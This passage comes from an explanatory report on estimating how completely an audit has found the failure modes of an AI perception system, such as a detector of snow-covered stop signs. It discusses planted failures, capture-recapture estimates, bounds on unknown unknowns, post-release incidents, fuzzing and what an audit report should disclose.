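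ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends these rules to AI components. Its introduction says that AI's uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for each project. The document has clauses on analysing datasets and collecting data from vehicles in use, but leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

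*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. An auditor needs those error rates to decide how many photographs of snowy signs must be tested without a failure.

### Planted failures

Researchers can measure a search's coverage by planting failures in a system and counting how many the search finds. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, did this with simple drawings of squares, circles and other shapes. They trained classifiers to detect squares, but deliberately mislabelled training images that had certain features, such as a square together with a circle. The classifiers were almost always wrong on images with those features and about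 99% accurate on the rest. Because the researchers knew every weakness, they could count the missed failures and the false alarms. They note that this isn't possible with real photographs, since nobody can list every meaningful group of images to check.

The main problem with planted failures is that researchers choose ones they can name. Plumb and colleagues used features such as colour, size and texture. The 130 models that Li and colleagues built to test SAIA mostly imitate known weaknesses. The recovery rates of Domino and GH-ESD likewise apply to slices that someone had already named.

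Suppose a detector has 20 real failure modes, 12 of which are easy to name, and a search recovers 90% of planted failures. If the search finds 90% of those 12 and none of the other eight, it covers 54% of the real failure modes. Planted failures can also be unusually severe. A search that finds a slice on which the classifier is almost always wrong may miss one on which the classifier is wrong a third of the time.

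In a fairer test, a separate team would plant the failures without knowing how the search works. Some of the failures should be hard to put into words, such as an error triggered by a faint pattern spread across the pixels.

### Overlap between independent searches

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂ animals, of which n₁₂ have tags. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the share of tagged animals in the second catch should be close to the share of the whole population, N, that the biologists tagged. This gives

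N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose one auditor finds 12 failure modes by typing descriptions and another finds 10 by clustering errors. Six failure modes appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the auditors have found 16, so about four should remain.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, that every failure is equally easy to find, and that the auditors can tell when they have found the same one. All three assumptions are doubtful here. If the detector has another 20 failure modes that neither auditor can put into words, the counts don't change, so the estimate is still 20 when the true total is 40.

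Missed matches between the auditors' findings raise the estimate instead. Johnson and colleagues found that people often word the same failure differently. If the two auditors recognise only three of their six shared findings, the estimate doubles to 40.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of capture-recapture that allow for some software bugs being easier to find than others and for testers differing in skill. Those versions need more searches, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of inspectors for capture-recapture in software inspection. Extra searchers don't help with a failure that none of them could find. A large overlap between searches is therefore weak evidence of good coverage, but a small overlap is a useful sign that more searching would probably find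 more failures.

### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

For road users, the chance of meeting an undiscovered failure mode matters more than how many remain. An auditor can estimate this chance from random cases. If s kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in n cases, the chance that the next case shows a new kind is about s/n. For example, if a detector fails in 14 different ways on 2,000 random photographs, and six of those ways appear only once, the estimate is 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

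*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends this estimate for deciding when to release software. The paper calls it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of runs.

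In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the probability of unknown unknowns. With a 95% bound, there is at least a 95% probability that the true value stays below the bound throughout the test, so a developer can check the bound after every case and stop when it is low enough. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents. Those agents use language, but the mathematics applies to any system.

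The bound took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%. In a version that relied partly on automatic labels, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 sessions in total.

Because this approach samples photographs at random, it can catch failures that nobody thought to describe, but it can miss rare conditions. Even if the chance of a new failure is 0.3%, the detector could still fail every time on a condition that occurs in 0.2% of photographs.

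The auditor can test rare conditions more often than they occur, as long as they know the sampling rates. If snow makes up 1% of driving but 20% of the test, each new failure in snow counts as 1/20 of a failure.

### Incidents after release

The most realistic test of coverage is to compare the audit with what goes wrong later. ISO 21448 requires developers to plan, before release, how they will monitor vehicles in use. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention on-board recorders that can capture emergency reactions and moments when a driver unexpectedly takes over.

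Suppose 15 of the first 25 incidents fit a description the auditor had tested. The estimated coverage is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 79%. This estimate may be too low, because failures the company found and fixed before release no longer cause incidents. It may also be too high, because a broad description such as "bad weather" fits many incidents without identifying their cause. The auditor should therefore finalize the list of descriptions before reading the incident reports.

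Incidents also don't reveal every failure, since nobody may notice if the car overlooks a stop sign at an empty junction. An incident in a condition that had passed the audit is especially informative, because the auditor can check whether the matcher would have selected that incident.

### Failures with no short description

Some faults leave nothing in a photograph for a matcher to recognise. ISO 21448 gives the examples of sensor noise caused by vibration and the optical properties of a windshield. Timing faults are another example, because every image looks normal. If the camera's images arrive 50 milliseconds later than the lidar's measurements, a car travelling at 108 km/h moves 1.5 metres in between, and software that combines the two may put a pedestrian in the wrong place.

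"The camera is 50 milliseconds late" is a short description, but a matcher can't detect the delay. Pixel-level faults are even harder to search for, because a classifier may react to a faint pattern that people don't notice and have no word for, like the signal properties in chest X-rays mentioned earlier.

Engineers can look for both kinds of fault without words. To test timing, they can delay the camera by 10, 20 and 50 milliseconds and measure what happens. This needs no matcher, but someone still has to suspect timing. Random testing depends less on suspecting a particular fault. In *fuzzing*, a program generates large numbers of varied inputs and watches for errors. *STADS* (2018) shows how to put an upper bound on the risk that the fuzzer's search space still contains an error when the fuzzer has found none. An annex to ISO 34502 (2022), a standard for scenario-based testing of automated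 driving, covers a related approach that uses constrained random tests to find unknown critical scenarios.

A bound from fuzzing applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, a fuzzer's sampling reflects the machine's randomness, not how people use the software. It may find thousands of pixel patterns that no camera would record and never produce a snow-covered sign.

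*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) starts from real mistakes and groups them by the training examples that influenced them. This could reveal a group caused by faulty training data even if the images share nothing that can be named. However, one of its tests used the same kind of planted failures as Plumb and colleagues, involving nameable features such as background and object colour, so success on that test doesn't show that the method can find failures that have no name.

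An auditor of a safety-critical system should search with words and also test with random inputs and deliberate changes to the sensors. Searching with words is better for finding conditions that people can recognise and act on, such as snow, while the other tests are better for finding faults that don't show in the picture.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing how the auditor searched. An audit report should state:

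- every description and paraphrase that the auditor tried, including those that revealed no failures, and who or what proposed them
- how many cases truly fitted each description, how the auditor drew them, and how many separate drives, patients or robot trials they came from
- the number of failures, the rule for counting them, and the upper bound on the failure rate
- the matcher's name and version, with its precision and recall on these data and the size of the hand-labelled samples behind them
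- which images were generated or edited
- which parts of the operational design domain had too few cases to test
- which tests without words the auditor ran, if any
- the version of the system under test

Auditors are probably most tempted to omit the recall figure, because measuring it means labelling many cases that the matcher rejected. If nobody has measured recall, the report should give the bound on the failure rate only for cases the matcher can find, and state that the rate for the whole slice is unknown.

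For the snow-covered stop signs, an entry might read:

> There were no misses among 50 covered signs drawn at random from the matcher's selections, one per drive. For covered signs the matcher can reach, this gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The matcher's estimated recall is 60%. If that estimate is right, the upper bound for all covered signs is 43%, because the signs it can't reach could all be misses. There were eight cases of covered signs at dusk, which were not tested.
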